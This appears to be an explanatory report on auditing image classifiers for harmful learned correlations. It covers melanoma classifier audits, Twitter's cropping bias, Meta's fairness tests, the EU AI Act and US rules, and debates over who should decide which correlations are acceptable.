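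2. A CLIP model turns each cropped image into a list of numbers, and the software averages these lists. The average, ϑ, is the neuron's position in a space where images and texts with similar meanings lie close together. A user can search this space by typing a word such as "watermark".
3. Someone writes down valid and spurious concepts, such as "ragged border" and "ruler". The CLIP model gives each phrase v a position in the same space.
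4. The software scores the neuron by its closest valid concept:

   a(valid) = max over valid v of [ s(v, ϑ) − s(∅, ϑ) ]

Here s is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two positions in the same direction, and ∅ is an empty text used as a baseline. The spurious list gives a second score in the same way. Another program then estimates how much each neuron contributed to the network's answers.

Suppose a neuron has a similarity of 0.31 to "ruler", 0.22 to its closest valid concept and 0.20 to the empty text. Subtracting the empty-text similarity gives it a score of 0.11 on the spurious list and 0.02 on the valid one, so a reviewer should worry if it also contributes a lot to melanoma predictions. If a neuron matches neither list, a person has to look at its images. For ImageNet's "ox" class, this inspection revealed neurons for palm trees, watermarks and Indian people.

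Dreyer and colleagues then audited a network trained to separate melanoma from other skin lesions. They turned the ABCDE rule into phrases such as "asymmetric lesion", "ragged border" and "blue-white veil". For "evolving" they used "crusty surface", a loose substitute, since one photograph can't show change over time. Their list of spurious features came from earlier studies and included hairs, plasters, red skin, rulers and skin markings.

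The network had neurons for blue-white veils and irregular streaks, which dermatologists look for when diagnosing melanoma. It also had neurons for red skin, blue plasters and measuring scales. Red skin and plasters contributed strongly to the answer "not melanoma", so a plaster beside a cancerous mole might make the network more likely to miss the cancer. Scales contributed slightly more to "melanoma" than to "not melanoma".

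The researchers tried two repairs. One deleted 40 of the 512 neurons in the second-to-last layer. The other retrained the network after removing images with these artefacts and randomly adding artificial artefacts to training images. Both raised accuracy on test images without artefacts, and accuracy on melanoma rose from 71.4% to 72.8%.

The repairs differed much more when Dreyer and colleagues added artefacts to the test images. After the deletion, a reddish tint still lowered accuracy on non-melanoma images by over 20%, probably because the remaining neurons carried traces of the artefacts. Only retraining made the network much less sensitive. The tint caused false alarms even though red skin had counted towards "not melanoma", presumably because tinting the whole picture also changes the colour of the mole.

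Dreyer and colleagues describe SemanticLens as working without human input, but whoever writes the two lists has already decided what counts as harmful. The matching can also go wrong. *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (2026) tested a CLIP model for pathology, the study of tissue samples, on 200 kidney-related concepts. On average, 83 concepts predicted the presence of each tested concept with an AUC of at least 0.65. A neuron labelled "blue-white veil" may therefore respond to something that often accompanies veils, so a dermatologist should check its images.

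### Dermatologists describe what changed

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, had dermatologists name the features themselves. They audited five classifiers:

- Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, two smartphone apps
- DeepDerm, a reproduction of a well-known academic model
- ModelDerm 2018, an academic model with a later version approved for use in Europe
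- SIIM-ISIC, a smaller reconstruction of the winner of a 2020 competition

For each classifier f, they trained a generator G to edit a photograph x until f gave a chosen answer. The target c runs from 0 to 9, one value for each tenth of the classifier's output range. Training pushes the generator towards three goals:

- A second network can't tell the edited image from a real photograph.
- The classifier gives the intended answer: f(G(x, c)) ≈ c/10 + 0.05.
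- A second edit can restore the original: G(G(x, c′), c) ≈ x, where c is the tenth in which x started. This discourages unnecessary changes.

The team used a red dot to demonstrate a flaw in an earlier version of this method. They added the dot to every melanoma image used to train the generator, but to none of the images used to train the classifier. The old generator changed the dot along with the lesion, so a reviewer could have wrongly concluded that the classifier relied on the dot. The revised generator did not change the dot.

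The generator made a "benign" and a "malignant" version of each photograph. The team discarded edits that didn't change the classifier's answer or that either dermatologist rejected for visible flaws. They used 92 ordinary photographs and 100 taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin, which gave 960 pairs across five classifiers.

Two board-certified dermatologists, each with six years' experience, judged the image pairs independently. Both were co-authors of the study, but they saw the pairs in random order and didn't know which version was which. For each pair, they chose the image that looked more like melanoma, then described every difference in their own words. After each had done 100 pairs, the team grouped their descriptions into a menu, but the dermatologists could still type in new descriptions. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so the full set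 would take one person about 24 hours.

| Medical standing | Features that influenced one or more classifiers |
|---|---|
| Dermatologists use it | Darker pigment in the lesion, more colours, atypical pigment networks, blue-white veil |
| Debatable | Brown spots, redness, hair or skin grooves around the lesion |
| Almost certainly undesirable | Lighting and colour balance |

Darker pigment came up in most pairs for every classifier. It usually went with a malignant prediction, as dermatologists would expect, but with a benign one when ModelDerm classified dermatoscope images, which it wasn't trained on. In one case ModelDerm missed a melanoma partly because the lesion was dark. A reviewer therefore has to judge the direction of a feature's effect as well as the feature itself.

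The team checked one finding by changing the colours of 20,260 dermatoscope images. Making the images pinker lowered DeepDerm's melanoma scores and raised Scanoma's, as the dermatologists' descriptions had suggested. Lighting could therefore shift the two classifiers' scores for the same mole in opposite directions.

In *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024), the team excluded the 4% of images that at least one of the two dermatologists had marked "unable to assess" because of visible flaws. The dermatologists usually agreed on whether a feature had an effect and in which direction, but not on how often it appeared. The team assigned a feature a direction only if the dermatologists had noted it at least twice as often in that direction as in the other. DeGrave warns that other experts might notice different features or group the descriptions differently.

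Scanoma agreed most closely with the dermatologists about which image looked more malignant, although some other classifiers were more accurate. A hospital that chose the classifier whose judgements best matched its doctors' could therefore end up with a less accurate one.

### Testing the audit itself

An audit like this assumes that the edits show what the classifier responds to. Rahman and colleagues tested that assumption for a related method. Their image generator has seven controls, one for each sign in the 7-point checklist, which is another guide to diagnosing melanoma. A separate network measured what each control changed.

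The effects of the controls were hard to separate. Turning up the pigmentation control raised measured pigmentation by 3.2 standard deviations but raised measured blue-white veil by 7.2. The matching control consistently had the largest effect for only four of the seven signs.

Rahman and colleagues also trained classifiers to detect one known sign each, to see whether the audit would find it. For the four usable controls, the audit identified the right sign in all 16 classifiers, compared with 11 for TCAV, the concept-score method that Adebayo and colleagues tested. But the audit also gave false alarms. Of 18 classifiers trained on shuffled diagnoses, which can't have learned anything about melanoma, 4 would have passed as pigmentation detectors.

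All 21 melanoma classifiers trained on real diagnoses from two large image collections gave higher melanoma scores when pigmentation increased, and their average response was about four times that of the classifiers trained on shuffled diagnoses. This supports DeGrave and colleagues' main finding. But no dermatologist examined the generated images, so the study can't show whether the pigment changed in ways that would worry a doctor.

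### Features that predict disease but aren't in the guidelines

The debatable features are the hardest to judge. No established guideline for diagnosing melanoma lists brown spots on the surrounding skin, but they can indicate sun exposure, a risk factor. Hair and skin grooves may show which part of the body is in the picture. A pink rim around a lesion can accompany melanoma, but also some harmless growths that resemble it. Dreyer and colleagues had put red skin on their list of spurious features.

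The main reason to keep such features is that medical criteria are incomplete. Rahman and colleagues mention a collection of skin images that experts labeled using the 7-point checklist. For 30.3% of the images, all seven labels match those of an image with a different diagnosis. The labels can't separate these cases, so a classifier that tells them apart has to use other information.

Doctors can also learn from what a classifier uses. Earlier research suggested that classifiers relied on sun damage around a lesion to recognise actinic keratoses, rough patches that can turn into cancer. DeGrave describes a later study in which this clue also helped people diagnose the keratoses. The same study found sun damage more often around melanomas than around harmless moles. A reviewer who rejected everything outside the guidelines would have dismissed this useful sign.

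There are also good reasons to reject these features. Brown spots pushed some of the five classifiers towards "malignant" and others towards "benign", and they can't both be right for the same patients. A doctor who disagrees with a classifier about an irregular border can look at the border again, but has no comparable way to check a clue whose meaning nobody knows.

Such a clue may also repeat something the doctor already knows. Suppose that 70% of people over 50 have brown spots and 30% of younger people do, whatever their diagnosis. If 75% of melanoma patients are over 50, but only 25% of people with harmless moles, the share with brown spots is

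- melanoma: 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60%
- harmless mole: 0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 30% = 40%

Brown spots then seem to multiply the odds of melanoma by 60/40, or 1.5, although they don't change the odds within each age group. They help a classifier that is given only the photograph, because they are a clue to age. But a doctor who knows the patient is over 50 has already multiplied the odds by 75/25, or 3. Multiplying them by another 1.5 because of the spots would count age twice.

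Several kinds of evidence could settle whether to keep a debatable feature:

- **Comparison of similar patients.** Researchers can check whether the feature still predicts confirmed diagnoses among people of the same age, with lesions on the same part of the body, photographed with the same camera.
- **New clinics.** If the feature points the other way at clinics that supplied no training images, the classifier shouldn't use it there.
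- **The cost of removal.** Developers can retrain the classifier without the feature and count the extra missed melanomas and false alarms.
- **A trial with doctors.** If doctors who learn to look for the feature make better diagnoses, it probably carries real information.

If brown spots turned out to be only a clue to age, the developer could give the classifier the patient's age directly and tell doctors that the score includes it. Until there is evidence about what the spots indicate, the right verdict is "undecided". What to do in the meantime depends on how the classifier is used, because a dermatologist who examines every patient anyway can tolerate an unexplained clue more easily than someone relying on a phone app at home.

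### How often experts agree

Few studies seem to report how often experts agree when judging a model's features, and the closest figures come from other tasks. In *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?* (2026), two pathologists used written criteria to decide which items to keep in a set of tests for AI models. They agreed on 93% to 96% of the items. In *PathoGaze1.0* (2025), ten pathologists diagnosed 60 tissue slides, and pairs of them agreed 75.7% of the time on average.

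Some agreement happens by chance, so researchers also report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The κ statistic is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.85 to 0.91 for the test items. For the slides it averaged 0.555, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement in roughly 45% of cases. When pathologists diagnosed a slide a second time, they repeated their earlier diagnosis in only 57 of 70 cases.

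Clear criteria may explain part of the difference, but the tasks are too different to be sure. Some criteria are also subjective. *ConceptM³oE* (2026) compared a pathologist's ratings of brain tumours with those that GPT-4 extracted from written reports. The two sets of ratings agreed more than 85% of the time on how densely packed the cells were, but only 70% to 75% of the time on how irregular they looked. Experts might agree even less about whether brown spots are acceptable evidence, because a biopsy can't answer that question.

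High agreement among experts about what an image shows also doesn't mean that they approve of the model. In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026), four pathologists labelled real tissue images and images generated from a network's features. The researchers treated agreement as a sign of consistent interpretation, and explicitly not as validation of the model. All four pathologists could recognise tumour tissue without knowing whether the network uses it correctly.

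Researchers have begun to use AI models for some of this sorting. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) includes instructions for a model that looks at chest X-ray features and marks those a classifier could use as shortcuts for detecting a collapsed lung. The instructions list chest drains, tubes, wires and printed text as examples. This list is little help with features whose medical value is disputed.

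### What medical training doesn't cover

Dermatologists can only describe changes that the generator makes and that they can see. DeGrave suspects that the generator rarely changes the size of a lesion, so the audit could miss a classifier's reliance on diameter, one of the five ABCDE signs. The audit also reveals little about rare features such as stitches. Some clues may have no name, like whatever reveals a patient's race in an X-ray.

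Medical training is also of limited help in judging whether a classifier is fair to different groups of patients. The dermatologists noticed that the surrounding skin was often darker in the "malignant" images, especially for the SIIM-ISIC classifier, which was trained on images of mostly light skin. The classifier might have been responding to skin tone or to poor lighting. DeGrave tried to separate the two by changing the brightness of images, but the conclusions depended on how he changed it. Either explanation would be worrying. Manufacturers often design cameras to expose light skin correctly, so lighting problems may affect people with dark skin more.

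Even a classifier that uses only signs from the guidelines can miss more melanomas in one group than in another. All five classifiers did poorly on 282 images from Stanford's clinics, which included many people with dark skin. Those images also included rare diseases and difficult cases, so the result doesn't show how much skin tone mattered. A hospital would have to compare error rates for similar lesions on different skin tones to find out. A dermatologist can explain what a missed melanoma does to a patient, but has no special expertise in deciding how large a gap in error rates between groups is acceptable.

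## Who has the authority to decide

In practice, the company that builds a classifier usually decides which correlations and gaps in error rates are acceptable, within limits that legislators set. The people in the photographs influence the decision mostly through complaints.

### Lists and defaults

Developers often decide which errors count as harmful by writing a list. Researchers at Meta published theirs. Goyal, Romero-Soriano and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors*, describe a test that runs a classifier on photographs of people and counts the harmful labels. They sorted some of the labels in ImageNet's full vocabulary by hand:

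| Category | Labels | Treatment in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Human | face, people | Correct |
| Possibly human | makeup, khimar, beard | A person has to check |
| Non-human | animal, swine, slug, snake, rat, and 12 names for apes, monkeys and lemurs | Harmful |
| Possibly non-human | dog, cat | A person has to check |
| Crime | prison | Harmful |

The test measures the share of each group's photographs that receive at least one harmful label among the classifier's five most probable labels, ignoring any below a chosen probability. Goyal and colleagues used about 3,000 faces from Casual Conversations, whose paid volunteers stated their own age and gender, and about 44,000 cut-outs of people from Open Images.

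Some of the label sorting is careful. "Dog" counts as harmful for Casual Conversations, where the pictures show only faces, but not for Open Images, where people often hold pets. Other choices are harder to defend. "Prison" is the only label under crime, and labels outside the table count as neither right nor wrong. The test would therefore not penalize a classifier for tagging a religious group's wedding clothes as "costume" or for wrongly reporting an oven in a picture of a woman.

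The results also depend on the probability cut-off, which Goyal and colleagues set at 0.1 for their main comparison. A higher cut-off removes harmful labels without retraining, but it also removes correct ones. They think the right balance depends on the task and give no general guidance. The choice of photographs also changed the ranking of the networks. Among the large networks, those trained without labels gave the fewest harmful labels for the faces. For Open Images, networks trained on Instagram pictures tended to give the most, whatever the training method.

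Developers have a reasonable claim to write such lists. They know the model and can test it before release, and a published list gives outsiders something specific to object to. But Meta's researchers were partly testing Meta's own networks, including one that Goyal had helped develop, and they concluded that large networks trained on very large amounts of unlabelled data did best overall. Outsiders can check that result, because the photographs are public and the researchers supply code, but they have less influence over what goes on the list. Goyal and colleagues warn that people may mistake a benchmark like theirs for a definition of fairness.

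A developer can also decide by changing a default. In February 2020, Google removed the labels "man" and "woman" from Cloud Vision, a service that other companies use to label images, and replaced them with "person". According to VentureBeat's *Google Cloud AI removes gender labels from Cloud Vision API*, a spokesperson said that appearance doesn't reveal a person's gender and cited Google's principle of avoiding unfair bias. The Next Web's *Google drops gender labels from image recognition to reduce bias* (2020) reported that Google told developers about the change by email.

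The change stopped the service from calling a woman a man, for every customer at once, but it didn't prevent anyone's network from using gender. A customer's classifier could still confuse female surgeons with nurses, and the customer could no longer use Cloud Vision to count the women among its errors. An auditor can work without Cloud Vision's gender labels. Goyal and colleagues object to training gender classifiers for fairness tests, so they take a face whose owner has stated a gender and check whether the faces that a network ranks as most similar have the same gender label. This takes more work because someone has to recruit volunteers.

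Microsoft later made a similar decision, announcing in June 2022 that it would withdraw tools that estimated gender, age and emotion from faces. Google kept a mention of avoiding unfair bias when it replaced its list of principles in February 2025. But it could have dropped that commitment, because the principles were company policy and customers had no vote on them.

### Twitter's image cropping

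Twitter used to crop photographs automatically to fit the preview in a post. The cropping software relied on learned correlations, as a classifier does, although it gave pictures no labels. A network trained on records of where people look in pictures scored each point of a grid for saliency, meaning how strongly it was likely to attract the eye. The software then cropped the picture around the highest-scoring point, or around the centre if the scores on the left and right were almost the same.

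In September 2020, Twitter users posted pictures that each contained a light-skinned and a dark-skinned person, and reported that the site's cropped preview favoured the light-skinned one. Others complained about crops that showed women's bodies instead of their heads. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) notes that Twitter had already audited the system internally for bias. A few striking examples don't prove a pattern, so one user ran 92 comparisons with portraits on a white background, in which the software favoured Black people.

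Three Twitter employees then investigated on a larger scale. Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, collected 2,788 celebrity portraits of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. For each pair of groups, they drew one portrait from each at random, placed the two side by side and recorded which person received the highest score. They did this 10,000 times per pair. Their standard was demographic parity, which here means that the software should choose both groups about equally often. It fails group a if

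P(a chosen) / P(b chosen) ≤ 1 − ε

where ε is the amount of inequality that the tester tolerates. The software chose white women over Black men 63.5% of the time, so the ratio for Black men was 0.365 / 0.635, or about 0.57. If the tester sets ε at 0.2, the software fails, but it would pass with a split of 45% to 55%. Overall, it strongly favoured women over men and more weakly favoured white people over Black people.

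The result for race depended on how the researchers presented the portraits. When they scored each portrait separately and compared the highest scores, the software favoured Black men over white men, and its preference for white women over Black women shrank. It still favoured women over men. Yee and colleagues suggest that the network responds to contrast, because light skin stands out against the dark backgrounds of most of the portraits. That would also fit the user's results on white backgrounds. The researchers call this explanation speculative and say it wouldn't excuse the disparity.

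To examine the complaint about women's bodies, they selected 100 tall pictures of each sex. The crop missed the head in at most three pictures per sex, usually because of a jersey number or a badge. The network therefore didn't seem to crop toward women's bodies in particular. But someone who sees a preview of a woman's torso doesn't know that a jersey number caused it, and may reasonably find it demeaning.

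Yee and colleagues mainly argue that better numbers wouldn't have solved the problem, because software that chose each group exactly half the time would still decide how people appear in their own posts. Leaving out the Black person also means something different in a photograph of software engineers than in a photograph of criminals, but both count the same under demographic parity. The software also always picked the highest score, however small the lead. If two faces scored 0.81 and 0.80, everyone who posted that picture would get a preview showing the face that scored 0.81.

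Yee and colleagues compared several alternatives for displaying pictures. Choosing the crop point at random, with higher-scoring points more likely, would spread attention across the picture, but crops would be unpredictable and users would have no control. Letting users choose the point would give them full control but take some effort. Showing the whole picture would need no neural network, although very long or wide pictures would appear small. They recommended removing automatic cropping where possible.

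Twitter had promised in October 2020 to rely less on the software and give people more choice. It tested a version without saliency-based cropping on a small group of users in March 2021 and released it to everyone in May. Complaints prompted the October promise. The published measurements can't have, because the researchers collected their portraits in November 2020.

That summer, Twitter also offered cash prizes to anyone who found further harms in the cropping software. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, generated artificial faces and altered them step by step. The scores tended to rise when a face became younger, slimmer or lighter-skinned. Yee and colleagues had measured race and sex but not age or body shape, so inviting outsiders added to the known problems.

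This case supports giving users a say, but few classifiers allow such an easy solution, in which Twitter could let the person who posted a picture decide how to crop it. A hospital, for example, can't resolve a dispute about a pneumonia classifier by letting patients choose their diagnosis. Even on Twitter, people in photographs posted by someone else still have no control over the crop.

### Bans and duties in the EU's AI Act

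Legislators can overrule companies. The European Union's 2024 AI Act bans some uses of AI and regulates others. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the Act's text with the changes that took effect on 27 July 2026.

Since February 2025, the Act has banned "biometric categorisation" systems that sort individuals by data such as facial images to work out their race, religion, philosophical convictions, politics, sexual orientation or sex life, or whether they belong to a trade union.

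The ban doesn't cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, or categorising biometric data for law enforcement. The Act's definition also excludes systems that are a minor but technically unavoidable part of another commercial service.

The ban depends on a system's purpose, so few learned correlations fall under it. It covers an app built to guess people's religion from their faces, but not a disease detector that happens to encode race. The ban also doesn't list sex, age or personality, so Google's old gender labels and Guenzel and colleagues' personality scores would fall outside it, although other parts of the Act may apply to them. For example, a separate provision bans software that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons.

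A ban has clear advantages. Elected representatives decide, the rule binds every company, and a developer can't escape it by showing that the system is accurate or errs equally often in each group. But legislators have to write in broad categories and compromise on exceptions. Because of the exception for law enforcement, the ban doesn't cover an area where a wrong guess about someone can be especially harmful.

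The Act prescribes a procedure for most other systems that it regulates closely. It calls these systems "high-risk", and they include software for selecting job applicants and many medical devices. The developer must examine the training and test data for biases that are likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate measures against them. The data must also suit the people and places the system is intended for. A developer who followed these rules would have had good reason to notice that pneumonia was far more common in Mount Sinai's X-rays than in the NIH's.

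The Act sets no limit on how large a gap between groups may be. Developers have to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the purpose, and reduce the remaining risk until it "is judged to be acceptable". The wording doesn't specify who judges. Because the developer runs the process, it judges first and makes much of the decision, though an authority may later dispute its judgement. Legislators had a good reason for this, since no single threshold would be right for both a pneumonia detector and software that ranks job applications. But a classifier's compliance with the Act doesn't mean that a public body has approved its correlations.

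### What human oversight can catch

The Act also requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They should also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. If a system identifies people at a distance, two qualified people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

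These rules help most with individual mistakes. Suppose a classifier wrongly reports pneumonia in 30 of 100 healthy patients on one ward and in 5 of 100 on another. A radiologist who corrects each false alarm protects those patients, but may never notice that most of the alarms come from one ward. Somebody has to count the errors by ward to find the pattern, and somebody has to decide whether it is acceptable. The Act requires developers to tell buyers how well a system works for specific groups, but only "when appropriate".

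### What the Digital Omnibus changed

To compare error rates by race, a tester has to know people's race. EU law gives special protection to personal data about race, health, religion and sexual orientation. The AI Act already allowed developers of high-risk systems to use such data to find and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to the developers and users of all other AI systems. A hospital can now use such data to check a classifier it bought, and a phone maker can use it to check whether its photo search works equally well for all ethnic groups.

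The permission applies only where using the data is strictly necessary. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the European Commission had proposed a weaker test of simple necessity and that legislators restored the stricter one. Users of the data also have to meet these conditions:

- No other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would work.
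- They restrict access, protect the data with measures such as replacing names with codes, and limit any reuse.
- They don't pass the data on or let other parties see it.
- They delete the data once they have corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
- They record why they needed the data.

Such protection is reasonable, because a list of patients by race or religion could do a lot of harm if misused. But the ban on sharing also makes independent checks harder. A patients' organisation that distrusts a developer's test can't use this permission to get the same data and repeat the test. The law also doesn't oblige anyone to look for bias in systems that aren't high-risk.

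The Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems as well, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on biometric categorisation | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for high-risk uses on the Act's own list, such as selecting job applicants | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk products under other EU safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
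| Duties for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, unless they are intended for public authorities. Selling one unit before the duties begin exempts later units of the same design. A company could therefore start selling an X-ray classifier to private clinics in July 2028 and continue for years without the bias examination the Act requires, although it would still have to comply with medical device law.

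The amended Act gives people at risk of discrimination an indirect way to get information. Public bodies that enforce equality law can demand a system's documentation through the authority that supervises the market, which has to cooperate with them and request the documentation from the company if necessary. These bodies would need the documents before they could challenge a developer's judgement that a risk was acceptable, and many of the documents won't exist until the duties apply.

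### US rules and discrimination by effect

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act. The Food and Drug Administration regulates diagnostic imaging software as a medical device, and developers usually need its permission to sell it. The agency assesses whether a device is safe and effective for its stated use. In draft guidance of January 2025, it recommended that developers report how well AI devices work for different groups of patients.

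A 2024 federal health rule also made hospitals and other providers that receive federal money responsible. It required them to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use factors such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. How it applies to image classifiers is less clear, because a chest X-ray network may receive only pixels and still encode the patient's race.

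US law also distinguishes intentional discrimination from disparate impact, in which a practice disadvantages a group without sufficient justification, regardless of intent. The distinction matters for learned correlations because developers rarely intend them. In April 2025, the president ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed such rules from its regulations for organisations it funds. Neither step repealed the federal employment law that lets job applicants sue over disparate impact.

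Supporters of the change argue that these rules push organisations to balance results between groups even when the differences have legitimate causes. Glocker and colleagues' matched comparisons give this concern some support, since they suggest that part of a gap in error rates can come from differences in age and disease. But a regulator that looks only for bad intentions will find almost nothing to object to in a neural network, even one that misses far more illness in one group than in another.

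### Tests set by people with different interests

Some researchers want the decision to be shared instead of assigned to a company or a government. In *Measuring and signing fairness as performance under multiple stakeholder distributions* (2022), Lopez-Paz, Bouchacourt and colleagues propose that everyone with an interest in a classifier collect test examples that reflect that interest. The classifier then passes or fails each test. They want every claim of fairness to come with the question "Fair under what examples, and collected by whom?"

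For a bank's face check, the tests might look like this:

| Who sets the test | Examples | Condition for passing |
|---|---|---|
| The bank | Attempts to log in with a photograph or a mask | Rejects at least 99% |
| An organisation for people with facial differences | Its members, using their own phones | Accepts at least 98% |
| A consumer group | Older customers in poor light | Accepts at least 98% |

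This would have helped in Che's example, where a laboratory certified a face check without a separate figure for people with facial differences. The organisation would only need to show that the check rejects its members. It wouldn't need to understand the network or agree with the bank on a definition of fairness.

Decisions are hard when the tests conflict. If the bank makes the check more lenient to accept more people with facial differences, it may also accept more masks. Somebody then has to decide which failure is worse, and whether a failed test prevents the release or only starts a discussion. The parties also have unequal resources. A bank can pay for thousands of test images, while a small charity may struggle to collect a hundred. A check with a true acceptance rate of 95% would still pass the 98% test by luck about 12% of the time if it were tested on only 100 people.

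*First-See-Then-Design* (2026) addresses conflicts between parties by estimating the benefit that each one receives from a decision rule, and then combining these benefits with a formula that represents a regulator's view of fairness. It deals with decisions such as hiring and lending, but the idea would also work for images. Imagine two versions of a skin-cancer classifier and two equally large groups of patients, with the benefit to each group on a scale from 0 to 10:

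| | Light skin | Dark skin | Average | Worse-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 9 | 4 | 6.5 | 4 |
| Version B | 7 | 5.5 | 6.25 | 5.5 |

A regulator who maximises the average chooses A, and one who gives priority to the worse-off group chooses B. The calculation usefully shows this disagreement, but the regulator still has to choose the formula.

### Juries of simulated annotators

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets a developer specify whose opinions should count. The method starts from a dataset that includes the annotators' answers and some of their personal characteristics.

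1. The developer fills the seats of a jury, for example with six women and six men.
2. A model learns to predict how each individual annotator would judge a new example.
3. The software draws annotators at random to fill the seats, predicts their judgements and averages them.
4. It repeats the draw many times and reports the median of the averages, along with information about who disagreed.

In the earlier example, 80% of women and 10% of men consider an error harmful. On average, a jury of six women and six men gives 0.8 × 6 + 0.1 × 6 = 5.4 votes out of 12 for "harmful", so the verdict is "benign". With eight women and four men, the average is 0.8 × 8 + 0.1 × 4 = 6.8 votes, and the verdict is "harmful". Unlike someone who recruits an ordinary panel, the developer has to choose the jury's composition openly and can see how a different one would change the verdict.

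In a trial on toxic online comments, moderators chose more diverse juries than the dataset would have given them, and this changed 14% of the classifications. The trial doesn't show that the new classifications were better, because there is no neutral standard to judge them by. The trial also covered only text, and judgements about images may be harder to predict.

The word "jury" makes Gordon and colleagues' method sound more democratic than it is. Real jurors hear evidence, argue and sometimes change their minds, whereas this method uses a model to predict the votes of annotators who never see the case and don't know their votes are being predicted. The model will also predict badly for groups with few annotators, who may be the most likely to suffer the harm. The method is therefore better suited to sorting thousands of similar items than to approving a medical classifier, for which a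 hospital could ask real patients.

### Audits led by users

Twitter's users noticed problems that experts had missed. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) reports that audits by small groups of experts often fail to find serious problems that everyday users detect soon after release. Users know their own circumstances and try things a tester wouldn't think of.

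Such audits usually start spontaneously and have less structure than professional ones, and researchers have tried to support them with tools. *MonitrLLM* (2026) describes work from 2022 in which people without technical training led large investigations of an AI system, using software that helped them form hypotheses, collect evidence and report it. In that trial, 17 people examined a program that detects toxic comments. They found problems that experts already knew about, as well as less familiar ones, such as the program flagging slurs that the targeted groups now use for themselves. The results are encouraging, but the trial was small and limited to text, and the software let participants test their suspicions on many comments at once, whereas someone rejected by a bank's camera can test only their own face.

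Who takes part also affects what an audit finds. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), a study of auditing tools designed with educators in Hawai‘i, cites workshops that revealed stereotyped pictures of non-Western cultures and a lack of disabled people in image generators' output. It also warns that recruiting auditors through crowd-work websites, as companies often do, may not be very productive. A crowd worker in another country could easily miss that a picture of a Hawaiian ceremony is insulting. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) found little empirical research on how users divide this work, so it is hard to predict when an audit will succeed if it has no dramatic example that spreads online.

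Users can find harm more easily than they can set a standard for it. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026) describes people involved with Kiva, a lending platform, struggling to explain how to measure fairness. One participant doubted that treating every loan the same was fair to borrowers, since the loans differed. The participants had useful objections, but someone else would have had to turn them into a test.

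Users can also be mistaken about the cause of a problem, or disagree with one another. In Yee and colleagues' jersey number example, the problem was real but the explanation was wrong. In Wang and colleagues' studies, women and men differed about which gender errors felt worse, so a company that only follows the loudest complaints may satisfy one group while making things worse for another.

### Comparing the deciders

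| Who decides | Knowledge | Exposure to the harm | Conflict of interest | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Know the model and data, but often not where customers use it | Usually low | Lose money if they delay or withdraw a product | To customers, and to authorities that enforce the law |
| Doctors | Know the disease and their patients, but have no special training in fairness | Low, though they see the consequences | May depend on the hospital that bought the system | To patients, employers and professional bodies |
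| Legislators and regulators | See many systems, but rely on companies' documents | Usually low | Face lobbying and political pressure | To voters and courts |
| Simulated juries | Reflect earlier answers from annotators | Depends on who fills the seats | The person who chooses the jury may want a certain result | The jurors have none, so the person who chose them must answer for the verdict |
| Users and people in the images | Know what happens to them, but rarely why | High | May put their own group's interests first | Little, unless they have a formal role |

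Developers can measure a correlation but are seldom harmed by it, and the people it harms can't inspect the network, so neither group should decide alone. A panel that includes both is better, but its members can disagree, and if they all share responsibility, a harmed patient may have nobody to hold to account.

The organisation that uses the classifier is probably in the best position to decide whether a correlation is harmful in its setting. A hospital knows its patients and can stop using the software immediately, whereas the developer may have customers in 20 countries. The hospital should name one person to make the decision and require that person to answer objections in writing. For a melanoma classifier, patients with dark skin should be able to add their own test cases and require a new review if the classifier gets them wrong. The developer should supply the measurements but not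 take part in the decision.

The hospital also has a conflict of interest, since it has paid for the software and may want the time it saves. An outside body therefore needs the power to overrule it. Otherwise, the hospital could record patients' objections and change nothing. Legislators should decide in advance which uses to prohibit for all hospitals and companies, because people may never find out about some uses and so can't object to them, such as when an employer uses software to guess someone's religion or sexual orientation from their face.

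## Acting on the verdict and checking it again

Once reviewers call a correlation harmful, the organisation using the classifier still has to choose a remedy. Retraining the network is the obvious remedy, but it can't resolve every objection and can make the classifier worse for some people.

| Choice | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the correlation alone | Reviewers judged it benign for this use | A camera above one meadow finds cows partly by the grass |
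| Reweight the training images or add new ones | The errors affect cases that are rare in the training data | A road camera misses cows on asphalt |
| Retrain or edit part of the network | The network detects the right features but relies too much on a wrong one | Graffiti counts as evidence for "freight car" |
| Restrict the use | The classifier works for some people or places only | A hospital keeps a detector that relies on chest drains out of its emergency department |
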